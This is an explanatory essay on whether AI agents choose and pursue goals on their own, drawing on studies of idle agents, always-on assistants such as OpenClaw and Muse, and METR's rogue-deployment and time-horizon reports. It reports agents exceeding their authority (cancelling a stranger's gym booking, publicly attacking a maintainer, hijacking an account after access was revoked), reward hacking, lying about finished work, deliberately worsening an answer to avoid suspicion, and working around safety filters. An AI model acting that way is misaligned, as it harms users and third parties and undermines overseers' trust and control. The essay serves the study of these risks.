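*Scheming* means covertly working against the people an AI is supposed to serve. *Propensity Inference* gives no general rate for it, partly because the behaviour was so rare. The first versions of its scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to change them to get enough cases to study. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme with guidance, but the models it tests, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

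Evidence from outside the laboratory has the opposite weakness. Common Dreams (2026) describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered thousands of cases that users had reported on the social network X. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, credible incidents of scheming rose 4.9-fold over the study period, while general negative discussion of AI rose only 1.3-fold. Growing hostility to AI therefore doesn't seem to account for the increase. But these incident counts don't account for how many agents were in use. If people were running five times as many agents by the end of the period, each agent would have been no more likely to scheme than before.

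Low rates of scheming can still matter at that scale. A model that schemed once in 10,000 runs would probably pass every test described here, but at a million runs a day it would scheme about 100 times a day.

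## Agents left without a task

In the blackmail experiments, models with no explicit goal still had an office job. Other researchers have removed the job too and recorded what the models do. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether current models choose goals, because the models have no assignment to follow.

### Ten cycles with nothing to do

An ordinary agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, stops when the model signals that it has finished. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes agents without this stopping point. Each cycle begins with a standing prompt that includes the words "You have no external task and can do what you want." The model then reasons and uses its tools. It can write, search and delete notes in a database, and it can send messages to a human operator, who answers but doesn't usually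 start a conversation. It can't run code or act on anything outside the loop. The model ends the cycle by writing a private note to itself. The program immediately starts the next cycle and gives the model that note along with the full history of its messages and reasoning.

Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. The agents found something to do in all 18 runs, and their behavior fell into three patterns.

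| Model | Runs spent building projects | Runs spent studying its own thinking | Runs spent philosophising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the project runs, o3 decided to build a store of knowledge and began with ant colonies. Ants find good routes by following chemical trails left by other ants, and some algorithms copy this method. o3 proposed adding a negative trail to warn ants away from bad routes. It wrote out the algorithm, worked out when it would settle and when it would oscillate, and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the code in its reasoning and found four bugs.

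Gemini tested whether it could predict its own actions. It forecast that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It then decided to predict only the general kind of action it would take. Opus started from the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank is replaced, and moved on to Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. When the operator questioned the connection, Opus conceded that it tended to make connections that were attractive rather than rigorous.

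### How much the patterns show

Three runs are too few to establish that GPT-5, o3 and Opus are completely consistent, as Szeider describes them. A model with a 70% chance of building projects in each run would build them in all three about a third of the time. The experiment also used low *temperature* settings, which make a model's choice of words less random and so tend to make repeated runs more alike. They didn't guarantee consistency, though, since Grok showed all three patterns at a temperature of zero.

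The operator may also have influenced what the agents did. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini averaged between five and eight messages to the operator per run, and none of them built a project. The other three models averaged at most 2.3 messages and account for all seven project runs. Perhaps conversation with a person led the first three models towards questions about themselves, or perhaps an agent with such questions has more reason to write to someone.

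Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. Szeider also suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards finishing tasks and producing something to deliver, which would explain why they made up a task as soon as they found they had none.

The agents often wrote as if they wanted things. Gemini explained its failed prediction by writing that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to reread its notes. A later experiment gives a reason not to rely on such remarks. In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) describes giving four models a task they could not complete, because the program rejected every submission and added a new requirement. The models rated how unpleasant this was on a seven-point scale each time they used a tool. Some had a tool that was described as clearing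 their internal buffers and restoring their balance, but it only returned a reassuring message. After using it, they rated the experience 1.17 points less unpleasant on average. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had little effect.

Szeider leaves open whether the reports were inaccurate or the message changed something inside the models, as a placebo can in people. In either case, the reports changed with the message's wording even though the task remained impossible throughout. A model's remark that it felt drawn to a subject is similarly weak evidence that it has a goal. Changing the circumstances and checking whether the model still works toward the same result gives better evidence.

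### Claude in conversation with itself

A *system card* is a developer's report on its tests of a model. For the May 2025 card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them an opening prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were exchanging thoughts on cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. One transcript contains the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" state and said it had not trained the model to reach it. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls being struck that basically all of them took the same course.

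Claude could have been trying to reach the bliss state, and Anthropic's automated safety tests offer some evidence for this. The model had a specific task or role in these tests, but it still drifted into the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, Claude began by laying out a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist-sounding verse. We would expect such different conversations to end in the same place if Claude had a goal, but this can also happen without one, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side. Each copy of Claude may simply have answered warmth with a little more warmth.

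In another version of the experiment, Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point. They typically stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks without reaching the spiritual stage. If they had been aiming for bliss, they would have had a reason to keep talking. This counts against calling the state a goal, but it isn't decisive, because the copies may not have foreseen where the conversation was going.

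The habit also changed quickly from one model to the next. For the April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about its uncertainty about its own experience, and half of Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published that June, has no section on such conversations.

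Anthropic noticed that all these models lacked direction when nobody set an objective. Some pairs began by inventing a small task to do together but lost track of it within a few turns.

A different test in the same card shows that a model can keep an invented activity going for much longer. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", it remarked on the pattern for about seven turns and then began an activity of its own. This was often a serial story that it developed over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers it had announced in advance. The model supplied that goal itself, since nobody had asked for a story. However, each of its turns was a reply to a message from the user, and it often tried to get the user to write something else.

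### Choosing potions

In an open conversation, it is hard to judge what a model has chosen or whether a person would have chosen differently. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer game about alchemy with six possible goals, so the choices can be counted.

On each turn, the player chooses which of six potions to brew and then picks ingredients in order. Each potion needs either two or four ingredients. The game shows whether the attempt worked, which helps the player work out the recipe. After a practice stage, the player has 144 turns of free choice. A surprise test then covers all six potions and two new ones whose recipes the player can infer from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model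 trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The people got no extra reward for learning recipes, so whatever they learned, they learned largely for its own sake.

To measure how varied a player's choices were, the researchers calculated their *entropy*, where p₁ to p₆ are the shares of turns spent on each potion:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

The result is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. A player who spent half the turns on one potion and divided the rest evenly would score 1.50. People averaged 1.67, so they spread their choices widely. They also tended to cycle through the potions once they knew the recipes.

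GPT-5, Claude and Qwen preferred the two-ingredient potions more strongly than people did, and most models were more likely than people to choose the potion they had just tried. Several also favoured whichever potion came first on the list, a preference unrelated to learning. GPT-5 and Qwen brewed their chosen potions successfully more often than people but did worse in the surprise test. A player who fails ten times, then finds one recipe and repeats it for the other 134 turns, will succeed 93% of the time but know only one recipe in six.

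Gemini was the main exception. It favored easy potions about as much as people did, and its scores on the six familiar recipes were nearly perfect. But its choices were less varied than people's. Runs of the same model also resembled each other more than different people did, so if a model chose a bad goal, many copies of it might well choose the same one.

Molinaro and colleagues asked some models to reason step by step, told some to act as human participants, and replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and with nonsense words. None of these changes made the models' choices much more like people's. The main comparison is limited because it used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The game also offers a fixed menu and requires a choice every turn, so it shows how a model selects a goal but not whether the model would start looking for one on its own.

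For the 2025 card, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and had it carry out whichever it preferred. It tended to prefer "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", to tasks with specific instructions. Anthropic suggested that this might show that the model values autonomy. But Opus 4 also slightly preferred easier tasks, and free choice tasks are among the easiest, so it may have preferred them partly for that reason.

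### An agent that writes its own task list

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes an agent built to set its own tasks. A user can give it prompts and feedback, but the agent decides what to attempt next, tries it, and stores what it learned for later runs.

The agent could follow complicated instructions, reuse stored information, and propose and solve tasks. However, it often repeated the kinds of task it proposed, depended heavily on how the researchers worded its prompt, and could not form a representation of itself. The paper describes one design qualitatively and gives no general rate for these failures. The repetition resembles the models' behaviour in the potion game, where they also did not use all the freedom they had.

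The sensitivity to wording matters more for the prerequisite claim. If a small change to the prompt changes which goals an agent sets itself, whoever writes the prompt still has considerable control over those goals. The paper, which aims for an agent that *appears* to choose its own goals, likewise describes such goals as always constrained by the agent's software or instructions, even when the instruction is as vague as to maximise its long-term creative impact.

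### Is "do what you want" an order?

Nobody told o3 to study ants, and it kept to the project for the whole run. In those two respects it resembles an agent that pursues goals spontaneously. But a person started the loop and a program restarted the model after every cycle, much as a timer starts some commercial assistants. In the prompt, Szeider also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have been disobedient. Both an obedient agent and a spontaneous one would have found something to do, so the experiment doesn't show which kind o3 was.

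As with the July agents, an outside cause doesn't by itself make the choice any less the agent's own. When a parent tells a child to go and play, the child still chooses the game. By that standard, o3 chose the ants. Unlike o3, children also start games without being told to and go back to them after an interruption.

Researchers could test for something similar. They could tell an agent that doing nothing is acceptable, or interrupt its project with an ordinary job and see whether it returns to the project without a prompt to do as it likes. They could also start the same model again without its notes, since a settled final goal ought to reappear. Szeider's repeated runs come close to this last test. GPT-5 built something in all three, but it spent one run refining designs and another setting up a system for organising knowledge, so it had a consistent way of working rather than a particular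 goal.

The runs are therefore evidence that models can choose short-term goals when prompted to, but not that a model will start by itself or keep a final goal once the prompt changes.

### No bids for power

None of these studies reports that a model left without a task adopted a harmful aim or tried to gain resources. Szeider checked for several warning signs and found that no agent asked for more capabilities, tried to continue past the end of its session, or complained about its limited tools or its existence in cycles. In Anthropic's 2025 preference test, Opus 4 preferred doing nothing to 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 8% of tasks that would do some good.

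The most telling case may be o3's unfinished program. The agent needed a computer to test its algorithm, and Omohundro and Bostrom would expect an agent in that situation to seek more resources. It could have asked a person for a way to run code, but it neither asked nor complained. Instead, it checked the program in its reasoning.

Szeider's agents had few ways to seek power, which limits what their restraint can show. Unlike the website agent, they couldn't run commands. They also had no money, couldn't reach other machines and couldn't copy themselves, so they could have sought power only by asking the operator. The main text of the prompt also doesn't mention that the run will end after ten cycles. It describes each response as leading straight to another cycle, so the agent has little reason to try to survive. The number of runs is also small. Finding no requests for more resources in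 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

The July 2026 agents were mostly newer models with difficult assignments, real networks to explore and training in persistence and teamwork. Because so much differed at once, the comparison can't show which of these differences led to the attacks. But it would be a mistake to infer how an agent would behave when it can reach a company's servers from how one behaved with a notebook and a patient operator.

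Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how the model behaved when used inside the company with real tools. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored, it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. The model had a task in these cases, so they don't show what it would do with the same tools and no task.

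## Assistants that run around the clock

Szeider's agents could choose what to do but could affect almost nothing outside their loop. Many people now run assistants that are told what to look after but can read their owner's email, use websites and change files. These assistants also start work without a new request.

### A timer, some text files and a set of logins

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The owner installs it on a computer, picks a model such as Claude, and talks to the assistant through an app like WhatsApp or Telegram. A timer also starts the assistant between conversations. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat migration*, the standard setup creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. OpenClaw sends the model a prompt, much as it would send a message from the owner,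 and the model replies or uses its tools. The owner can edit or delete the job.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes an earlier version of the check, in which the default prompt tells the model to read a checklist if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. The program discards that reply, so the owner sees nothing. A sample checklist includes checking the inbox for anything urgent. The prompt also tells the model not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which discourages it from pursuing a goal after the owner has moved on.

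The model has no memory between runs, so OpenClaw gives it text files to read. The table lists the main files from OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and the notes attached to each scheduled job.

| File | What it contains | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Standing instructions and priorities | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
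| Daily logs | A record of each day | Today's and yesterday's, at the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner |
| Job notes | What to check, plus anything the agent has added | Every run of that job |

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes these files as a light framework that gives a model a persistent identity and memory. An owner who swapped the files would have a different assistant running on the same model.

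The assistant acts by running commands and using its owner's accounts. OpenClaw stores logins outside the folder where the assistant normally works, but the assistant's tools can reach other files on the computer unless the owner turns on a sandbox to confine them. OpenClaw gives the assistant a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asks, but nothing in the software enforces it.

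### Forty-eight chances a day

An assistant that runs a check every 30 minutes has 48 chances a day to act without a request. Suppose its owner has asked it to watch for urgent email and goes to bed at eleven. The checks find nothing until half past six, when a message arrives cancelling that afternoon's flight. A cautious assistant would alert the owner, but one with broader permissions might book another flight with a saved card and move two meetings before the owner wakes up, without being asked to do either.

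In practice there will be fewer than 48 checks a day, because the job waits while the agent is busy and skips a run if the checklist is empty. If the owner limits checks to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., there will be at most 26. But at the full rate, an assistant that did something seriously wrong in one check out of 1,000 would do so about every three weeks, and about a third of its checks would happen while its owner slept.

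The timer provides one part of spontaneous goal pursuit, because it starts the assistant without a request. The files provide some of the continuity, because a goal written in them outlasts any single run. Neither gives the assistant a final goal. The owner wanted to hear about urgent email, and the assistant rebooked the flight because it thought that would help.

Two features come closer to letting the assistant choose its goals. In the earlier version, if the checklist was missing altogether, the check still ran and the model decided what to do. The agent can also update the notes it will read on its next run. It might add a line about comparing air fares every morning because the last ticket was expensive. Later runs would follow that line as if the owner had written it, and might add others. After a few months, the assistant could be working on things its owner never wanted. OpenClaw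 limits this somewhat, since an agent on a scheduled run can change the notes for that job but not for others. Owners can also read the notes, though many probably won't.

The best-known incidents had more ordinary causes.

### A place in the gym class

Claude, running through OpenClaw, cancelled a stranger's gym booking in Australia. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* reports that the user, Andrew, first noticed that the assistant had exploited a flaw in the booking software to book a class further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list. It did so by removing someone ahead of him, and couldn't put that person back when he asked.

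In this account, both steps followed from Andrew's requests, so the timer played no part. The agent's mistake was to treat a question as an order. A human assistant might have answered that it was possible, but only by taking another customer's place. Andrew already knew that the agent would use a flaw to get a booking, but he didn't know that it would displace someone else.

TechRadar's AI editor responded by adding a sentence to every prompt. It forbids the agent to exploit vulnerabilities, alter other people's bookings or do anything irreversible without asking. That would have covered this case, but models don't reliably follow such instructions, as o3's behaviour in the shutdown test showed. It would be safer to use software that blocks irreversible actions until the owner confirms them, provided the software can recognise which actions are irreversible.

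### A rejected contribution

In early 2026 an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that after the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, and accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

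The agent's owner later released its system prompt, the standing instructions it ran on. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that these instructions were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour, and conclude that the agent was probably misaligned rather than maliciously prompted. If the released prompt is genuine and complete, the owner didn't order the attack. But the wording may still have encouraged it, as Irregular's prompts may have encouraged the break-in at MegaCorp. Finding out whether it did would require running the matplotlib agent many times with different instructions.

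Its motive is also uncertain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as a strategic attempt to get the code accepted, in which case the attack served an instrumental goal. Insulting the code's reviewers is a poor way to win them over, though public pressure sometimes works. The model may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a rejected contributor writes an angry post. Anthropic thinks something similar happened in its blackmail tests. Neither explanation requires the agent to have chosen a final goal, and Shambaugh faced a public attack in either case.

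The case resembles the one in AISI's July tests, in which an agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code. What the matplotlib agent did was much less dangerous, but it happened in ordinary use rather than in a test.

### Muse, Dots and the word "Always"

Large companies now sell always-on assistants to people who would never install OpenClaw. The Indian newspaper Mint describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as working 24 hours a day to find bargains, book restaurant tables and check email. An assistant that checks email all night has to start most of those checks without a new request from the user.

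An assistant can start work unasked and still need approval for some actions. Meta announced on 8 September 2026 that Muse needs permission for sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something. Mint reports that Muse also runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from others, and that a system called Sentinel controls its internet access.

That month the technology reviewer Matt Robb found that Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected to approve any offer first, but later realised that he had chosen "Always" at Muse's permission prompt. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer.

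Muse was pursuing the goal Robb had given it, so the dispute is about what he had authorised. By choosing "Always", he had replaced separate approvals with a standing one, probably without realising how much it covered. Asking more often is only a partial remedy, because someone who sees 20 permission requests a day has a strong reason to choose "Always". Offering that option only for actions the user can undo would help. Robb could perhaps have cancelled the sale, but the buyer would still have known his address.

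### Counting incidents on X

The matplotlib case comes from an attempt by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to count such incidents. They collected about 3.4 million posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with words suggesting deceit, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, the 4.9-fold increase that news reports repeated.

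The count covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes disobedience that the agent did not try to hide. Nearly three quarters of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score. Only the matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. In one typical example, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an owner revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over a different agent's account and kept posting.

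Some of the most damaging incidents look more like incompetence than scheming. Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and recreate an environment, and Google's Antigravity wiped a whole drive after its user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding may explain such cases better than a hidden aim does.

The researchers checked Opus's scoring against two human reviewers on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Opus's agreement with the reviewers' consensus was 0.77, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include clear examples, whereas only about one in 200 of the filtered posts qualified. If Opus wrongly counted one ordinary post in 1,000 as a report, about 180 of the 895 reports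 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts would probably not reveal that error rate. But a steady error rate couldn't explain the increase, because the number of filtered posts grew only 1.7-fold.

A more serious weakness is that people choose what to post. They tend to share dramatic failures, and a famous case may prompt others to look for similar ones. Many professionals can't publish their work, and less technical users may not notice that anything is wrong. The total is therefore probably too low, and the sample contains too many coding agents.

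The Centre has since counted more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" for 2026, most of them posted by software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The term covers the gym case, so it does not necessarily mean that nobody could switch the system off. Mint reported that METR's database held up to 44 incidents by May in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. The difference shows how much such totals depend on where researchers look and what they accept as evidence.

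### Who was awake at the time

Most people would say that an assistant that rebooks a flight at 6:30 in the morning acted spontaneously. A person set the timer that started it, but that doesn't settle whether the choice to rebook was the assistant's own. A better test is how the assistant behaves when its instructions change.

The timer makes an assistant spontaneous only in the sense that it starts unasked. An OpenClaw agent that follows its checklist will stop looking for urgent email if the owner deletes that line. An agent that restored the line, or kept checking without it, would be much closer to having a goal of its own. It would resemble a night watchman who cares about a building and may still worry about a broken window after his employer has dismissed him.

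It hardly matters to the victim what started the agent. The gym customer would still have lost the place if a scheduled check had prompted the cancellation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", since a broad goal and real-world access are enough. A timer does make harm more likely, because the agent has more chances to go wrong and the owner is often not watching.

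Starting an agent with a timer matters more for blame. When an agent acts on a request, someone made that request at a known time, and others can judge what that person should have expected. When a timer starts the agent, the owner may be asleep and may have written the checklist months before. The owner may not know about the timer, because OpenClaw's setup creates the job automatically. Some of the responsibility then plausibly shifts to whoever chose that default and to the company that trained the model. The timer bears none of it, so saying that the agent acted on its own is a poor excuse for anyone who could have turned the timer off.

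Good records make these disputes easier to settle. OpenClaw keeps a history of each scheduled job's runs, and Muse keeps a log of its actions, so an investigator with access could tell whether a message or a timer came first. Shambaugh had no access to such records for the agent that attacked him, and its instructions became public only when its owner chose to share them.

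## What agents still fail to do on their own

A timer can start an assistant without anyone present, and a text file can preserve its goal between sessions, but its owner can still turn it off. To keep running after that, an agent would need other computers to run on and would have to keep people from finding and stopping it there.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI companies' own agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It covers the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested the models, read the reasoning they wrote out before acting, and received private information about how staff used them.

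METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

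### Why an agent would want more computing power

Most of the evidence about motive concerns agents trying to finish their work, not agents with ambitions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers charity that focuses on AI risk, describes a typical case. Someone gave Claude Opus 4.6 a password for an account with an older model, GPT-3.5, and told it to use that model to solve a problem, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead.

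Users and developers normally limit how much computing an agent may use, so any agent with a hard task has some reason to look for more. Agents also have a reason to cheat. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of tries. Another agent, told to make a program faster, disabled the timer. Newer models are not reliably more honest about their work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% and 10% for the two models before it.

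80,000 Hours says that rogue deployments would serve the models' "own independent goals, like acquiring more compute". Its examples support the weaker claim that models seek computing power as a means to complete the user's task or score well on it. By the strict definition, that is not spontaneous goal pursuit. If METR is right that such agents could start a rogue deployment, they could do so without ever choosing a final goal.

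METR reports that it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations such as the blackmail experiments. Its report doesn't rule out egregious actions it didn't know about, or an agent with a long-term goal that has done nothing dramatic yet. Still, the agents of early 2026 were poor at concealment, so a common drive for power would probably have left traces. That inference will weaken as agents get better at hiding things.

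The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish, although they had no right to approve the report. They could withhold private information or withdraw without public notice, so a fifth company could have taken part and left. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

### Forty-four broken instructions

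METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Each is scored for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. Both were present in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. For example, one agent that had obtained an answer key made its answer slightly worse because it reasoned a perfect score would look suspicious. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

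The list is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. METR contributed 18 incidents from its own tests, chosen as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. The companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each level of severity, including seven from Opus 4.7's own system card. METR also can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

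In some incidents, agents came close to doing what is needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment. But keeping one running against a determined effort to stop it appeared to be well beyond the abilities any of them had shown.

### Measuring ability in human hours

METR is better known for its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

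success = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms count doublings. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6. A 64-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent succeeds about 23% of the time. The table gives the curve's other predictions for the same agent.

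| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |
| 256 hours | 8% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone or keep a goal. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, and a thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, so they are longer than an experienced employee would need.

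A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. An early estimate put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

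Time horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours.

However, a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that they hardly found 30-minute tasks more difficult than 2-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily fits fairly well, so the more recent growth is less likely to be an artefact of the scale.

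### A test with too few hard tasks

METR warns that its 2026 task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best agents were completing nearly every task in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

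With so few hard tasks, small decisions about the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

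METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement and a program can't check the answer.

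### The same models at work

Several critics think the time horizon has misled people about what agents can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since an assistant that failed half the time would be useless for most jobs. The curve partly supports his objection. If it holds that far, an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about five minutes. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability accurately.

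Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. A program scores them, the agent never has to deal with anyone else, and its mistakes rarely have consequences. A rogue agent trying to avoid shutdown would have opponents, and one mistake could expose it, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent could survive in hiding.

Figures from inside AI companies support the critics' lower estimates of agents' ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the tasks in the two groups are treated as taking three and six hours, the same curve with b = 0.6 gives a horizon of between two and a half and three hours, far below 16. Ramez Naam, in *The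 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure hours. An OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and would finish one of METR's tasks sooner than METR's contractors do. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which still leaves a substantial gap. A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

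Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Success on real work roughly doubled in seven months, so at least some benchmark progress carries over.

### A shop and a $5,000 budget

Letting an agent run a business comes closer to testing whether it could support itself. In one experiment that 80,000 Hours describes, Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access, and instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs, it made nothing.

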